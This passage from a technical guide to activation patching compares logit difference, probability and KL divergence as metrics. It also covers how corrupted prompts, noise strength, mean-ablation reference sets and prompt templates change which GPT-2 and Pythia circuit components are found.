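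The shape of the softmax curve could produce a gap in this direction. Suppose the right answer starts with log odds of −4, a probability of 0.018. Adding 1 to its logit raises the probability by 0.029, and adding 2 raises it by 0.101, so doubling the effect in logits multiplies the effect in probability by 3.4. The order can also reverse between the two metrics when effects are summed over layers. Three layers that each add 1 have a larger summed effect in logits than a single layer that adds 2 (3 against 2), but a smaller one in probability (0.088 against 0.101).

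### Which heads turn up in the IOI task

Zhang and Nanda patched each head of GPT-2 small in turn on the indirect object identification task and averaged the effect over 500 prompts. They corrupted the prompt by replacing the second "John" with "Mary" or by adding noise to its embedding. They counted a head as found if its average effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean effect. The table groups the heads by the classes Wang and colleagues assigned, with the size of each class in brackets.

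| Corruption | Metric | Name movers (3) | Negative name movers (2) | S-inhibition (4) | Induction (2) | Duplicate-token (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | Logit difference | 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 5.5 | none |
| Token replacement | Probability | 9.9 | 10.7 | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 5.5 | none |
| Token replacement | KL divergence | 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 5.5 | none |
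| Gaussian noise | Logit difference | 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| Gaussian noise | Probability | none | 10.7, 11.10 | 7.9, 8.6 | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| Gaussian noise | KL divergence | none | 10.7, 11.10 | 7.9, 8.6 | 5.5 | none |

Under token replacement, all three metrics give the same five helpful heads. The only difference is that the negative head 11.10 is missing from the probability list.

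The metrics disagree more when noise is added to the embeddings. Only logit difference picks out head 8.10 and the name mover head 9.9. Probability and KL divergence give head 0.10 a negative effect large enough to count, while logit difference gives it a smaller negative effect. Head 0.10 is a less clear-cut duplicate-token head that the table's count leaves out, and Wang and colleagues had evidence that it helps with the task. Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise causes the negative effect, because a head in the first layer reads the noisy embeddings directly.

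Four heads (5.5, 7.9, 8.6 and 10.7) appear in every row. But heads 9.6 and 10.0, two of the three name movers, are missing from all of them, so agreement between metrics doesn't show that a list is complete. The researchers found both when they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead of the second "John".

### How probability misses head 11.10

In the token-replacement run, the average probability of the clean prompt's answer ("Mary", in the running example) is 0.03. A probability can't fall below zero, so no head can score lower than −0.03. The mean effect is 0.003 and the standard deviation is 0.015, which puts the lower detection line at

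$$0.003 - 2\times 0.015 = -0.027$$

To count as found, a negative head has to score between −0.030 and −0.027, which means cutting the probability of "Mary" from 0.03 to below 0.003. Head 11.10 scores −0.022, so it isn't found, even though it removes almost three quarters of the remaining probability.

The upper line, for helpful heads, is much easier to cross than the lower one. It is at 0.033, which corresponds to raising the probability from 0.03 to 0.063. If we treat the averages as coming from a single prompt and assume the patch changes only the logit for "Mary", a head has to add about 0.8 to pass the upper line and subtract about 2.3 to pass the lower one. Head 11.10's score corresponds to subtracting 1.34, too little to pass the lower line. A head that added 1.34 would score 0.076, more than twice the value of the upper line.

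The threshold is partly responsible, since head 11.10 lies 1.67 standard deviations below the mean and a threshold of 1.5 would have included it. But Zhang and Nanda also tried a corruption where a lower threshold is unlikely to help. They replaced all three names with unrelated ones, so that "John and Mary … John" became something like "Alice and Bob … Carol". The original answer then has a probability of about 0.0005, so a head that reduced it to zero would score only −0.0005. They found neither negative head using probability, but could still detect both using logit difference. With Gaussian noise on the second "John", the answer has a probability of 0.13, which can fall far enough for both negative heads to pass the threshold.

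This failure depends on the answer's probability before patching. Noising patches the clean run, where that probability averages 0.48 and could rise or fall substantially, but Zhang and Nanda didn't test noising. Log-probability has no lower bound, so it drops by 1.3 when the probability falls from 0.03 to 0.008.

KL divergence can also miss negative heads, for reasons that are less clear. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the first "John" and "Mary" with random names and kept the second "John", logit difference found all three name movers and both negative heads. Probability found only head 9.9. KL divergence found the three name movers but neither negative head, and it missed both negative heads again when noise replaced the random names. A floor can't explain why KL divergence missed them, because the KL effect can fall without limit as the patched output moves away from the clean one. Zhang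 and Nanda comment only on probability's failure.

### Other tasks, other disagreements

Logit difference doesn't always find the most negative heads. Zhang and Nanda studied the greater-than task, the earlier example in which a war has to end after it began. They corrupted 300 prompts by changing the last two digits of the starting year to 01. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) had already identified heads 6.9, 7.10, 8.11 and 9.1 using more elaborate methods.

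| Metric | Helpful heads found | Negative heads found |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1, 10.4 | none |
| Probability | 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 | none |
| KL divergence | 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 | 10.7 |

KL divergence recovers the four earlier heads and is the only metric that identifies a negative head. The "logit difference" here is a difference of summed logits, which gives unlikely years as much weight as likely ones. Under Gaussian noise, head 6.1 counts as negative by summed logits but as helpful by both probability and KL divergence. Zhang and Nanda consider the noise results on this task unreliable, so the reversal is weak evidence about what 6.1 does, but it shows that two metrics can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a head helps.

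In a third task, a four-layer model fills in an argument name in Python documentation. The researchers scored each head at each token position over 200 prompts. With token replacement, they found seven combinations of head and position using logit difference, three using KL divergence and two using probability. The shorter lists are subsets of the longer ones, and all three include heads 3.0 and 3.6 at the last position. Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) had already found that these two heads move the argument name directly. The extra heads may contribute earlier in the computation, but a longer list isn't by itself evidence of a better metric.

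Dividing by a small probability can produce sharp peaks in a metric, as it did for arithmetic prompts in GPT-J. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) used a metric whose first part is the change in the correct answer's probability divided by that answer's probability in the corrupted run. Zhang and Nanda reproduced the metric's very sharp peak at certain layers and traced it to the denominator, which is usually tiny under token replacement. A 0.01 rise in probability scores 0.2 if the corrupted probability is 0.05, but 20 if it is 0.0005, so the second prompt would almost entirely determine an average over the two.

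### Partial effects and flipped answers

Accuracy can differ from logit difference even more than probability does. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) patched single directions in GPT-2 small's activation space instead of whole components. Their prompt pairs differed only in whether "John" or "Mary" came first in the opening clause, and the patch was meant to make the model name the giver instead of the recipient. They measured its effect by the fractional drop in logit difference and by interchange accuracy, the share of patched runs in which the model predicts the giver. A 100% drop on a prompt means the two names end up with equal logits.

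One direction in the MLP of layer 8 reduced the logit difference by 46.7% on average but changed the prediction in only 4.2% of runs. On a prompt with the typical logit difference of 3.5, a drop of that size cuts the odds in favour of the right name from about 33:1 to about 6.5:1, so the model still predicts the right name. Makelov and colleagues prefer the logit-based score for this reason. Several components usually contribute to the same signal, and if their effects roughly add up, three of this strength would flip the answer, though none could alone.

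The two scores also diverge when the average drop is large. Another direction, in the residual stream, lowered the logit difference by 111.5% on average but flipped only 45.1% of predictions, so an average drop of more than 100% doesn't mean that the model changed its answer on most prompts.

Neither score measures whether the model normally uses the direction. Makelov and colleagues argue that it doesn't use the one in layer 8. That direction is the sum of two parts. The first differs between the prompts but can't affect the output, while the second can affect the output but normally hardly varies. Patching along the direction uses the variation in the first part to activate the second. When they removed the first part, the 46.7% fell to 13.5%. Patching the whole MLP gave −8%. Logit difference correctly measured the effect of the intervention, but it would be a mistake to read that effect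 as the direction's role in an ordinary run.

### KL divergence as a default

Conmy and colleagues (2023) favoured KL divergence in the ACDC paper because it counts departures from the clean output in either direction. A circuit search that minimises it therefore can't improve its score simply by dropping the negative name movers. Zhang and Nanda accept KL divergence as a reasonable metric for circuit discovery, though they generally recommend logit difference.

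Heimersheim and Nanda reply that the metric also tracks irrelevant variation. In a hypothetical example, the model assigns 49% probability to "Mary", 1.4% to "John" and the remaining 49.6% to all other tokens on the clean prompt. One patch doubles the probability of "John" to 2.8% and lowers that of "Mary" by the same amount. Another leaves both names unchanged but shifts probability among the other tokens, so that two groups that had equal shares of the remainder now have 73% and 27% of it.

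| Patch | Change in logit difference | KL divergence from the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Moves 1.4 points from "Mary" to "John" | −0.72 | 0.0045 |
| Reshuffles the other tokens | 0 | 0.059 |

The reshuffling scores 13 times as high by KL divergence, although it doesn't affect which name the model prefers. This is a problem when looking for the heads that choose between the names, but not when checking that a circuit reproduces the model's full behaviour on these prompts, because that check should detect the reshuffling.

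In a check on newer models, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found little difference between KL divergence and a more targeted score. In *Weight Patching*, they studied how instruction tuning changes Llama models of 3 to 13 billion parameters by transplanting activations or weights from the tuned model into the base model while keeping the prompt fixed. They scored components in the later layers by the KL divergence between the resulting next-token distribution and the tuned model's, and by how well the final residual stream aligned with a direction associated with the instruction. They describe the two sets of patterns as "qualitatively similar" and report the KL version in the main text. The comparison doesn't include logit difference, and individual components could still differ between metrics, as head 11.10 does in Zhang and Nanda's token-replacement results despite a similar overall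 pattern.

KL divergence can also hide the shape of a response. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues pushed an early activation of GPT-2 small away from its original value in 100 small steps. The final-layer activations hardly moved at first, then changed sharply. The researchers measured this as the straight-line distance between final-layer activations with and without the push, because they found that KL plots "tend to obscure" the flat stretch at the start. This is probably because KL divergence is quadratic near the clean run. A change one tenth as large gives a divergence about one hundredth as large, so even a response that grew steadily from the first step would look flat at the start. For the same reason, ranking components by KL divergence after noising exaggerates the gap between strong and weak ones.

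### Choosing a metric and reading a disagreement

Logit difference has the strongest support as a metric for finding which components make the model prefer one answer to another. In the IOI experiments, it found every correctly signed head that either of the other metrics found, and it kept working when the corrupted probability was close to zero. Using it requires a meaningful wrong answer, usually the one the corrupted prompt elicits, and a check of the correct answer's own logit or log-probability to rule out damage that resembles recovery. When many answers are acceptable, the greater-than results are a reason for caution with summed logits, and the log odds between acceptable and unacceptable answers would be a better choice.

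Probability suits questions about what the model is likely to write, such as how often it would sample the wrong name. An effect on probability should be reported with its baseline, since a drop of 0.02 is small from 0.48 but close to the maximum possible from 0.03. Probability is a poor metric for finding negative components in a corrupted run that has already removed the answer.

KL divergence is useful for testing whether a component affects the output at all. It is the natural choice when there is no obvious wrong answer to compare against, or when the aim is to reproduce the full model. In noising, it gives the size of an effect but not its direction, so determining whether the component helps requires a second, signed metric. Accuracy is best reserved for testing whether a finished intervention changes the model's answers.

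When metrics disagree about a component, the pattern often suggests what to check next:

- **A clear effect on logit difference but almost none on probability** usually means that the answer started near 0 or 1, or that the patch mainly moved the wrong answer. The baseline and the two separate logits distinguish these cases.
- **A large KL divergence with no change in logit difference** means that other tokens moved, or that both names moved together. Listing the tokens whose probabilities changed most shows whether the component does something relevant, such as promoting names in general.
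- **Opposite signs**, as with head 6.1, call for a look at single prompts. The metrics may be weighting prompts or answer tokens differently, or the corruption may have pushed the model into unusual behaviour.

If a component scores close to the detection threshold, as 11.10 does when measured by probability, its score and distance from the threshold are more useful to report than just whether it was found. With a threshold of two standard deviations, a head at 1.67 and a head at 0.1 are both "not found".

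## Choosing the corrupted prompt

Patching a component has no effect if it computes the same thing on both prompts, however much the model relies on it. The choice of corrupted prompt therefore determines which properties of the sentence an experiment can trace.

Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in" to show how the corrupted prompt affects which components patching finds. Patching in activations from an Italian version of the sentence locates where the model stores the language. Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that process the landmark, and changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" locates the parts that select which fact to recall. Similarly, a contrast between Angela Merkel and Joe Biden finds components that distinguish the two leaders, but not those that detect that the sentence is about political leaders or represent that the answer should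 be a country.

### What each change to the John and Mary sentence traces

The table lists ways to corrupt "John and Mary … John", where the right answer is "Mary". Every row except "Mary and John … John" comes from Heimersheim and Nanda.

| Corrupted prompt | What changes | What the contrast traces |
|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob … Alice | Who the two people are | Where the model represents the names |
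| John and Mary … Mary | Who gives and who receives | The recipient's name and position |
| Mary and John … Mary | Who receives, though the recipient still comes second | The recipient's name, but not position |
| Mary and John … John | The order of the names | The recipient's position, but not name |
| John and Mary … Alice | No name repeats | How the model detects the repetition |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All three names, and none repeats | All the components relevant to the task |

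The prompt "Mary and John … Mary" makes Mary the giver, although Heimersheim and Nanda describe it as keeping each person's role. They correctly list it as keeping the recipient's name at a fixed position.

In "Alice and Bob … Alice", the first name still repeats and the second is still the answer. A head that signals only that the first name was repeated behaves the same on both prompts, so comparing them can't reveal its effect. If the second name repeats instead and the first is the answer, that signal changes, and the comparison can reveal the head's effect.

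The corrupted prompt "Mary and John … John" has the same answer as the clean prompt "John and Mary … John", so the total effect is close to zero and is not a meaningful divisor. A single patch can still have a large effect, because it puts information about one name order into a run on the other. For example, a head that directs attention away from the first name is correct for the clean prompt but wrong for the corrupted one. Makelov and colleagues used this pair when they tried to make the model name the giver.

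The corrupted prompt "John and Mary … Alice" gives the model no reason to prefer John or Mary, so the logits for the two names should be roughly equal. A patch that only disrupts the model should then leave the logit difference near zero, so it won't be mistaken for one that restores the original behavior.

Multiple-choice questions allow a similar separation. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses two kinds of corrupted prompt, one that swaps the symbol of the correct option and one that swaps its content.

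### Narrow and wide contrasts

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes to the prompt for exploration, when the aim is to find components and work out what each one tracks. They illustrate the reason with a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". In this circuit, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron raises the logit of "Prize" when it receives both words.

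If the corrupted prompt replaces both "Nobel" and "Peace" with random words, restoring the head alone does nothing because "Peace" is still missing, so denoising finds only the neuron. If the corrupted prompt replaces only "Nobel", restoring the head is enough to bring back "Prize". If it replaces only "Peace", the head copies "Nobel" in both runs, so restoring it has no effect. Replacing one word at a time therefore shows that the head depends on "Nobel" and not on "Peace", which replacing both at once couldn't show.

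Noising with a wide contrast has the opposite problem of flagging too many components. When both words are corrupted, overwriting the head, the neuron or either word's embedding breaks the completion. In a real model, the list of flagged components can be so long that it isn't very informative. Heimersheim and Nanda say that narrow contrasts help with both methods, because they make denoising more sensitive and noising less so.

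Confirming a finished circuit requires a wide contrast between the clean and corrupted prompts. The usual test overwrites everything outside the circuit with corrupted activations and checks whether the behaviour persists. Suppose a proposed IOI circuit omits the heads that detect the repeated name. If those heads signal only which position repeats, "Alice and Bob … Alice" gives them the same activations as the clean prompt, so overwriting them changes nothing and the incomplete circuit passes. "Alice and Bob … Charlie" has no repeated name, so using it would reveal that the circuit is missing those heads.

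Different corruptions can lead to some of the same components. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) searched for the circuits in the protein model ESM-3 that detect repeated segments, and found a shared core of components under several kinds of corruption. With some corruptions, the circuit also included other components. But all the corruptions targeted the same ability, so they were more likely to agree than contrasts that change different properties of a sentence.

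### Which name to corrupt

Zhang and Nanda compared two choices of which name to corrupt in the IOI task. The table shows the heads they found by patching clean activations into the corrupted run, with token replacement as the corruption method and logit difference as the metric.

| Class | Second "John" becomes "Mary" | First "John" and "Mary" become random names |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 9.9 | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 |
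| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| S-inhibition | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | none |
| Induction | 5.5 | none |

Corrupting the second "John" misses at least two of the three name movers with every metric. Corrupting the first two names finds all three in five of the six combinations of metric and corruption method, but it finds nothing outside the name movers and their negative counterparts.

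The S-inhibition heads probably disappear from the results because they act before the name movers. The corrupted prompt reads something like "Alice and Bob … John", which doesn't contain "Mary". Restoring an S-inhibition head can direct the name movers to the second name, but that name is "Bob". Only restoring a head whose saved output contains "Mary" can recover the answer. If the corrupted prompt instead changes the second "John" to "Mary", both original names are still in the opening clause, so redirecting attention is enough. Noising should reveal the S-inhibition heads with either corrupted prompt, because it removes their signal while the model runs on a prompt that still contains "Mary", but Zhang and Nanda didn't test noising.

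The detection threshold of two standard deviations may partly explain why heads 9.6 and 10.0 are missing from the first list. Each S-inhibition head influences several name movers at once, and its large effect raises the threshold for other heads.

The two lists together contain nine of the circuit's 26 heads, two more than the longer list alone. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying different tokens wherever the task allows.

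### Token replacement and Gaussian noise

Adding Gaussian noise to the token embeddings corrupts a prompt without requiring a second one. Meng and colleagues set the noise's standard deviation to three times that of the embeddings, so noise accounts for about 90% of the variance of each resulting vector. The vector doesn't match any token the model saw in training. Token replacement, by contrast, produces an ordinary sentence.

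Corrupting a prompt with noise and corrupting it by replacing tokens can give very different estimates of where a computation happens. When Zhang and Nanda restored groups of MLP layers at the last subject token in their factual-recall experiment, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak hardly stood out with token replacement. Across group sizes, the highest value was 2 to 5 times as large with noise. The gap appeared with both probability and logit difference.

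But noise doesn't always exaggerate peaks. On addition and subtraction prompts in GPT-J, replacing the two numbers gave a peak up to four times as sharp as adding noise did, and on multiplication prompts the two methods gave nearly the same result. So a correction factor for noise wouldn't work.

On the greater-than task, Zhang and Nanda describe the heads found by the two methods as mostly disjoint. The overlap depends on the metric. With logit difference, three of the five helpful heads (7.10, 9.1 and 10.4) are the same for both methods. But with every metric, noise misses head 8.11, which earlier work had also identified.

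Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise breaks the mechanism they want to measure, and they looked for signs of this in the IOI circuit. On 500 clean prompts, the name movers' attention to "Mary" averaged 0.58. When the second "John" was replaced with "Mary", the pattern stayed the same with the names' roles reversed. When noise was added to the second "John" instead, attention to "Mary" fell to 0.26, close to the 0.21 on the first "John".

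The split in attention between the two names is weak evidence on its own. Noise hides which name was repeated, and a model working normally might also divide its attention without that information. An ordinary sentence with no repeated name, such as "John and Mary … Alice", would be a useful control.

A second experiment gives stronger evidence. Zhang and Nanda restored the clean outputs of the S-inhibition heads, which normally direct the name movers' attention. Under token replacement, this raised the normalised logit difference to 1.04, slightly more than full recovery, and nearly restored the name movers' usual attention. Under noise, the logit difference reached only 0.49, and the attention pattern stayed abnormal. If noise had only removed the signal about the repeated name, restoring that signal should have worked about as well as it did under replacement. Zhang and Nanda speculate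 that, under noise, corrupted information also reaches the name movers by other routes.

On clean prompts, head 0.10 attends from the second "John" to the first and signals the repetition. This pattern largely disappears when the second "John" is noisy, which fits the negative effect estimated for the head under noise.

Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative, and it comes from one circuit in one small model. They recommend token replacement whenever possible, and noise only for tasks where no similar token exists or the replacement would change the prompt's length. *Stochastic Chameleons* (2025) still adds noise, at three standard deviations, to study how irrelevant context misleads models.

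### How much noise

Anyone who uses noise also has to choose its strength. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with noise only slightly weaker than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still give the right answer, which leaves little for a patch to restore.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested nine noise amplitudes from 0.01 to 5 on GPT-2 small. They found circuits at each amplitude with a gradient-based approximation and compared them using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The index's coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) peaked at an amplitude of about 0.2, where some pairs of circuits overlapped much more than others. The average overlap was not necessarily lowest there.

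Méloux and colleagues conclude that the amplitude is part of the experimental question, because different components may respond to small and large disturbances. They recommend testing a range of amplitudes and reporting how the result changes. The value 0.2 comes from whole circuits in one model, so it isn't a general boundary between safe and unsafe noise.

### The reference set in mean ablation

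Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over a reference set of prompts. It needs no corrupted partner for each clean prompt, but it does introduce a second prompt distribution. If the reference set $R$ contains the prompts $r_1,\dots,r_N$, the effect on a prompt $x$ is

$$e_m(c;\,x,R) \;=\; m\Big(M\big(x \mid a_c \leftarrow \tfrac{1}{N}\textstyle\sum_{j} a_c(r_j)\big)\Big)\;-\;m\big(M(x)\big)$$

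The estimate therefore depends on both the prompts being tested and the prompts used to compute the average. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) explains that replacing an activation with the average removes information that varies across the reference set and keeps information that is constant. If every reference prompt is a sentence about people giving things, the average still indicates that a name comes next. An average over random web pages would lose much of that information, so components that predict names in general would start to look important. Zero ablation, which sets the activation to zero, removes the constant information too.

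Miller and colleagues show the difference between setting an activation to zero and replacing it with one from another text, using a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. The program computes what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection carries only the positions of the characters, which don't depend on the text, so replacing its activation has no effect, but setting it to zero breaks the program. An earlier benchmark had counted this connection as part of the correct circuit, so three search methods that used replacement, or an approximation to it, seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues also used replacement to define the correct circuit, and adapted two of the methods to score connections, all three recovered it perfectly.

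The size of the reference set also affects the estimate. Miller and colleagues ablated everything outside Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit and measured how much of the full model's logit difference remained. Wang and colleagues had reported 87%, using averages over about seven sentences per template with three unrelated names. The score rose steadily as Miller and colleagues enlarged the reference set. It was lower when they replaced each average with the activation from a single reference prompt, which they call resampling. The drop was statistically significant when they ablated whole components ($p = 10^{-5}$) but not when they ablated connections.

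These two results are consistent, because an average over one prompt is just a resampled value. An average over a small reference set keeps traces of the particular names in it. For independent prompts, the typical deviation from the true mean shrinks with $1/\sqrt{N}$, so it is 38% of a single activation's deviation with seven prompts and 10% with a hundred. These traces can interfere with the circuit under test, though Miller and colleagues didn't isolate this as the cause. Estimates for single components use the same averages, so they can have the same problem.

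Resampling can also supply a specific wrong answer in cases where mean ablation only removes the right one. In another of their tests, Pythia-2.8B chooses an athlete's sport from three options. Mean ablation of the whole model gives an accuracy of about 33%, which is chance. Resampling the whole model gives 0%, because the corrupted prompt always names an athlete from a different sport. If the metric changed linearly with a component's activation, patching in the mean activation would have exactly the average effect of patching in the activation from each reference prompt. If the two effects differ when the reference set is the same, the difference must come from non-linearity in the later layers or in the metric.

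Using mean values instead of values from corrupted prompts can change the result greatly or not at all. On IOI in GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues found the same 20 connections with both. On the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, they found 28 connections with mean values and 16 with values from corrupted prompts. The Jaccard index of 0.571 implies that all 16 were among the 28.

### What to fix and what to vary

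Before computing any effects, a researcher should write down which property differs between the clean and corrupted prompts and which properties stay the same. The researcher should then keep the rule for generating corrupted prompts fixed. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, supplies a fixed corrupted prompt for each clean one because the choice of corrupted prompt largely defines the task. For mean ablation, the researcher should also fix the source and size of the reference set, which should be large enough that doubling it barely changes the estimate.

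The same plan should include any rule for discarding prompt pairs. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, keeps only pairs whose clean score is positive and exceeds the corrupted score by more than 0.5. This avoids dividing by a very small total effect, but it restricts the estimate to prompts where the model succeeds and the corruption works.

It is worth varying which token is corrupted, using at least two narrow contrasts to find components and a wide one to check the finished set. Experiments that add noise should also vary its amplitude, and comparing mean ablation with resampled values takes little compute. The results for each contrast should be reported separately. For example, a head with an effect of 1.5 when the names swap roles and 0 when new names fill the same roles probably tracks the roles, but averaging the two effects to 0.75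 would hide this.

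## Testing whether an effect holds on other templates

Whichever contrast a researcher chooses, the rest of each prompt comes from a template. A component that responds to something in the template, such as a position or a phrase, can have the same measured effect as one that performs the task.

### What a set of templates holds fixed

Wang and colleagues generated their IOI prompts from 15 frames. One of them reads "Then, [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE]. [B] gave a [OBJECT] to", where A is the recipient and B the giver. They filled the slots from a list of 100 English first names and short lists of places and objects. Because every entry is a single token, each word of a frame stays at the same position in every prompt, so the activation at the second name in one run can replace the activation at the second name in another. They used both orders of the names, usually labelled BABA ("John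 and Mary … John") and ABBA ("Mary and John … John").

The prompts therefore have much in common besides the task. Within a frame, the prompt length and the positions of the names never change. In all 15 frames, "and" joins the two names, only the giver's name repeats, and the last word is "to". Adding more names to the lists would not change any of this.

Suppose a head copies the fifth token of the text to the output, and the corrupted prompt replaces all three names with unrelated ones. The table shows how the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" changes when a researcher restores the head's clean output.

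| Clean prompt | Fifth token | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Then, John and Mary went … John gave a bag to | Mary | Rises |
| After John and Mary went … John gave a bag to | went | No change |
| Then, Mary and John went … John gave a bag to | John | Falls |

On the first frame alone, this head would look like a name mover. A head that copies the word after "and" is harder to detect, because it raises "Mary" on every BABA prompt in the set, regardless of the names' positions. It raises "John" on every ABBA prompt, so its average effect over an even mixture of the two orders is close to zero, although its effect on each prompt is large. A frame without "and", such as "John met Mary at the store. John gave a bag to", would reveal that the head depends on that word.

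An early warning about narrow text samples came from *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), a study of the language model Google released in 2018. It examined the sentences that most strongly activate a given neuron. Within one dataset, these sentences often seemed to share a simple theme, but the theme changed from one dataset to another. The paper traced this illusion partly to common text collections covering only narrow slices of possible English sentences, and fifteen frames cover a far narrower slice. The method describes what activates a neuron, not how the neuron affects the output, but a patching effect depends on the same activations.

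### A separate circuit for every prompt

Méloux and colleagues found that paraphrased prompts can yield very different circuits. To find out why, Wu and colleagues looked for a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, spread over the task's templates. They did this for IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M.

They scored edges with a variant of the blended-input method. At each step, the variant multiplies the gradient by the activation's change in that step, rather than by an equal share of its total change. For each prompt, they kept the edges with the largest absolute scores, then computed the Jaccard index between the edge sets for every pair of prompts.

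Wu and colleagues used a measure called unfaithfulness to choose how many edges to keep. When everything outside a circuit is held at its corrupted value, the circuit reproduces some share of the change in the metric between the corrupted and clean prompts. Unfaithfulness is the distance between that share and 1. They chose a circuit size at which the average unfaithfulness over all prompts fell below 0.2. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the average did not fall below 0.2 even with 6,000 edges, about a fifth of the edges in the model, so they used 6,000.

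In both models and on all three tasks, the circuits varied with the template. The clearest case was subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the templates formed two groups that had almost no circuit edges in common, although circuits within each group overlapped substantially. Noise alone can't explain this pattern, even though a circuit from a single prompt is noisier than one from an average over prompts, because noise would also have reduced the overlap within each group.

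The agreement set has 15 frames, each in a singular and a plural version, which differ in where they place the noun that the verb must agree with. In "The teacher from the cities", that noun is "teacher", so attention heads have to carry its number forward to the last position, where the model predicts the verb. In "The teachers that the parent", the next verb must agree with "parent", which is already at the last position. This difference could produce two groups of circuits, but the experiment doesn't isolate it from other differences between the frames.

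### Using one prompt's circuit on another

Low overlap matters most if a circuit from one template doesn't work on another. Wu and colleagues exchanged the circuits of two agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. One was "The senators like to watch television shows and", and the other contrasted "The teachers the parent" with "The teachers the parents". The score is the total probability of the right verb forms minus that of the wrong ones.

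| Run on the clean prompt | Senators | Teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.353 | 0.120 |
| The prompt's own circuit | 0.336 | 0.072 |
| The other prompt's circuit | 0.257 | −0.224 |

With the borrowed circuit, the model kept most of its score on the senators prompt but came to prefer the wrong verb form on the teachers prompt. Wu and colleagues conclude that a patch meant to encourage plural verbs encouraged singular ones. They label one of the two teachers prompts as clean in their table and the other in their text, but the score changes sign either way.

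The negative score doesn't necessarily mean that the borrowed circuit pushed the output in the wrong direction. Everything outside the circuit stays at its corrupted value, so a circuit that did nothing would leave the corrupted prompt's score, which normally favours the wrong form. The table omits that score. If it is below −0.224, the circuit moved the output slightly towards the right form, but not far enough to favour it. Either way, the result is a failure for anyone who wants to steer the model.

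The two circuits have 712 and 754 edges and share 164 edges (a Jaccard index of 0.126). Two random sets of those sizes would share about 18 of the graph's roughly 30,000 edges. The circuits therefore share about nine times as many edges as chance would give, even though they failed to transfer in one direction.

### Whether sparse models merge their circuits

A model with few non-zero weights has less room for a separate mechanism per template, so it might use one circuit for a whole task. Wu and colleagues tested this on code models that Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) had trained with most weights held at zero. In one task, the model closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the other, it predicts what follows "else" or "elif" in a Python branch. The table gives the average Jaccard index between circuits from different templates. Each circuit contains about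 5.2% of the edges.

| Model | Quotation marks | Else or elif |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.369 | 0.393 |
| 14.8 million non-zero weights | 0.306 | 0.363 |
| 3.7 million non-zero weights | 0.312 | 0.392 |
| 0.9 million non-zero weights | 0.342 | 0.450 |

Among the sparse models, the overlap between templates rises as the number of non-zero weights falls. But the model with 3.7 million non-zero weights has about the same test loss as the dense model, and its templates overlap no more than the dense model's. Forcing many activations to zero as well lowers the overlap further.

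The overlap between circuits for different tasks also rose with sparsity, and Wu and colleagues call this rise comparable to the one on the quotation-mark task. They suggest that the remaining components may each serve more purposes. If so, two templates would share more components even without sharing an algorithm. Without the comparison between tasks, the rise in the last two rows of the table would have looked like evidence for a merged circuit.

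If two circuits are the same size and have a Jaccard index of $J$, they share a fraction $2J/(1+J)$ of their edges. That is 48% for an index of 0.312 and 62% for 0.450. Two random circuits that each contain a fraction $f$ of all edges have an expected index of about $f/(2-f)$, or 0.027 at 5.2%. These templates' circuits differ in about half of their edges, which is a much smaller difference than the one between the two agreement groups, which have near-zero overlap.

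### Name order and wording in the IOI task

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, that circuits depend on the template. Their method needs neither patching nor a corrupted prompt, so the choice of corruption can't explain their result.

The method, ACC++, looks for what makes a head attend from one token to another. It splits the residual stream into the outputs of earlier components, then splits each output along directions that influence the head's attention. It ranks these pieces by their estimated contribution to the attention weight and removes them, largest first, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed pieces are the signals that caused the head to attend there. The method starts with the heads that directly affect the answer, then repeats these steps for the heads that sent them signals.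 The circuit for an IOI prompt averages 85 nodes and 154 edges in GPT-2 small, and 76 nodes and 147 edges in Pythia-160M.

Franco and colleagues traced a circuit for every IOI prompt that the model answered correctly, from a set balanced over both name orders and 15 wordings. They then clustered the circuits by Jaccard distance. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly by name order into an ABBA cluster and a BABA cluster, and wording made no clear difference within either. In Pythia-160M, they formed a larger number of small clusters that corresponded to the wording. A set of templates would therefore have to vary both name order and wording to capture the main source of variation in both models.

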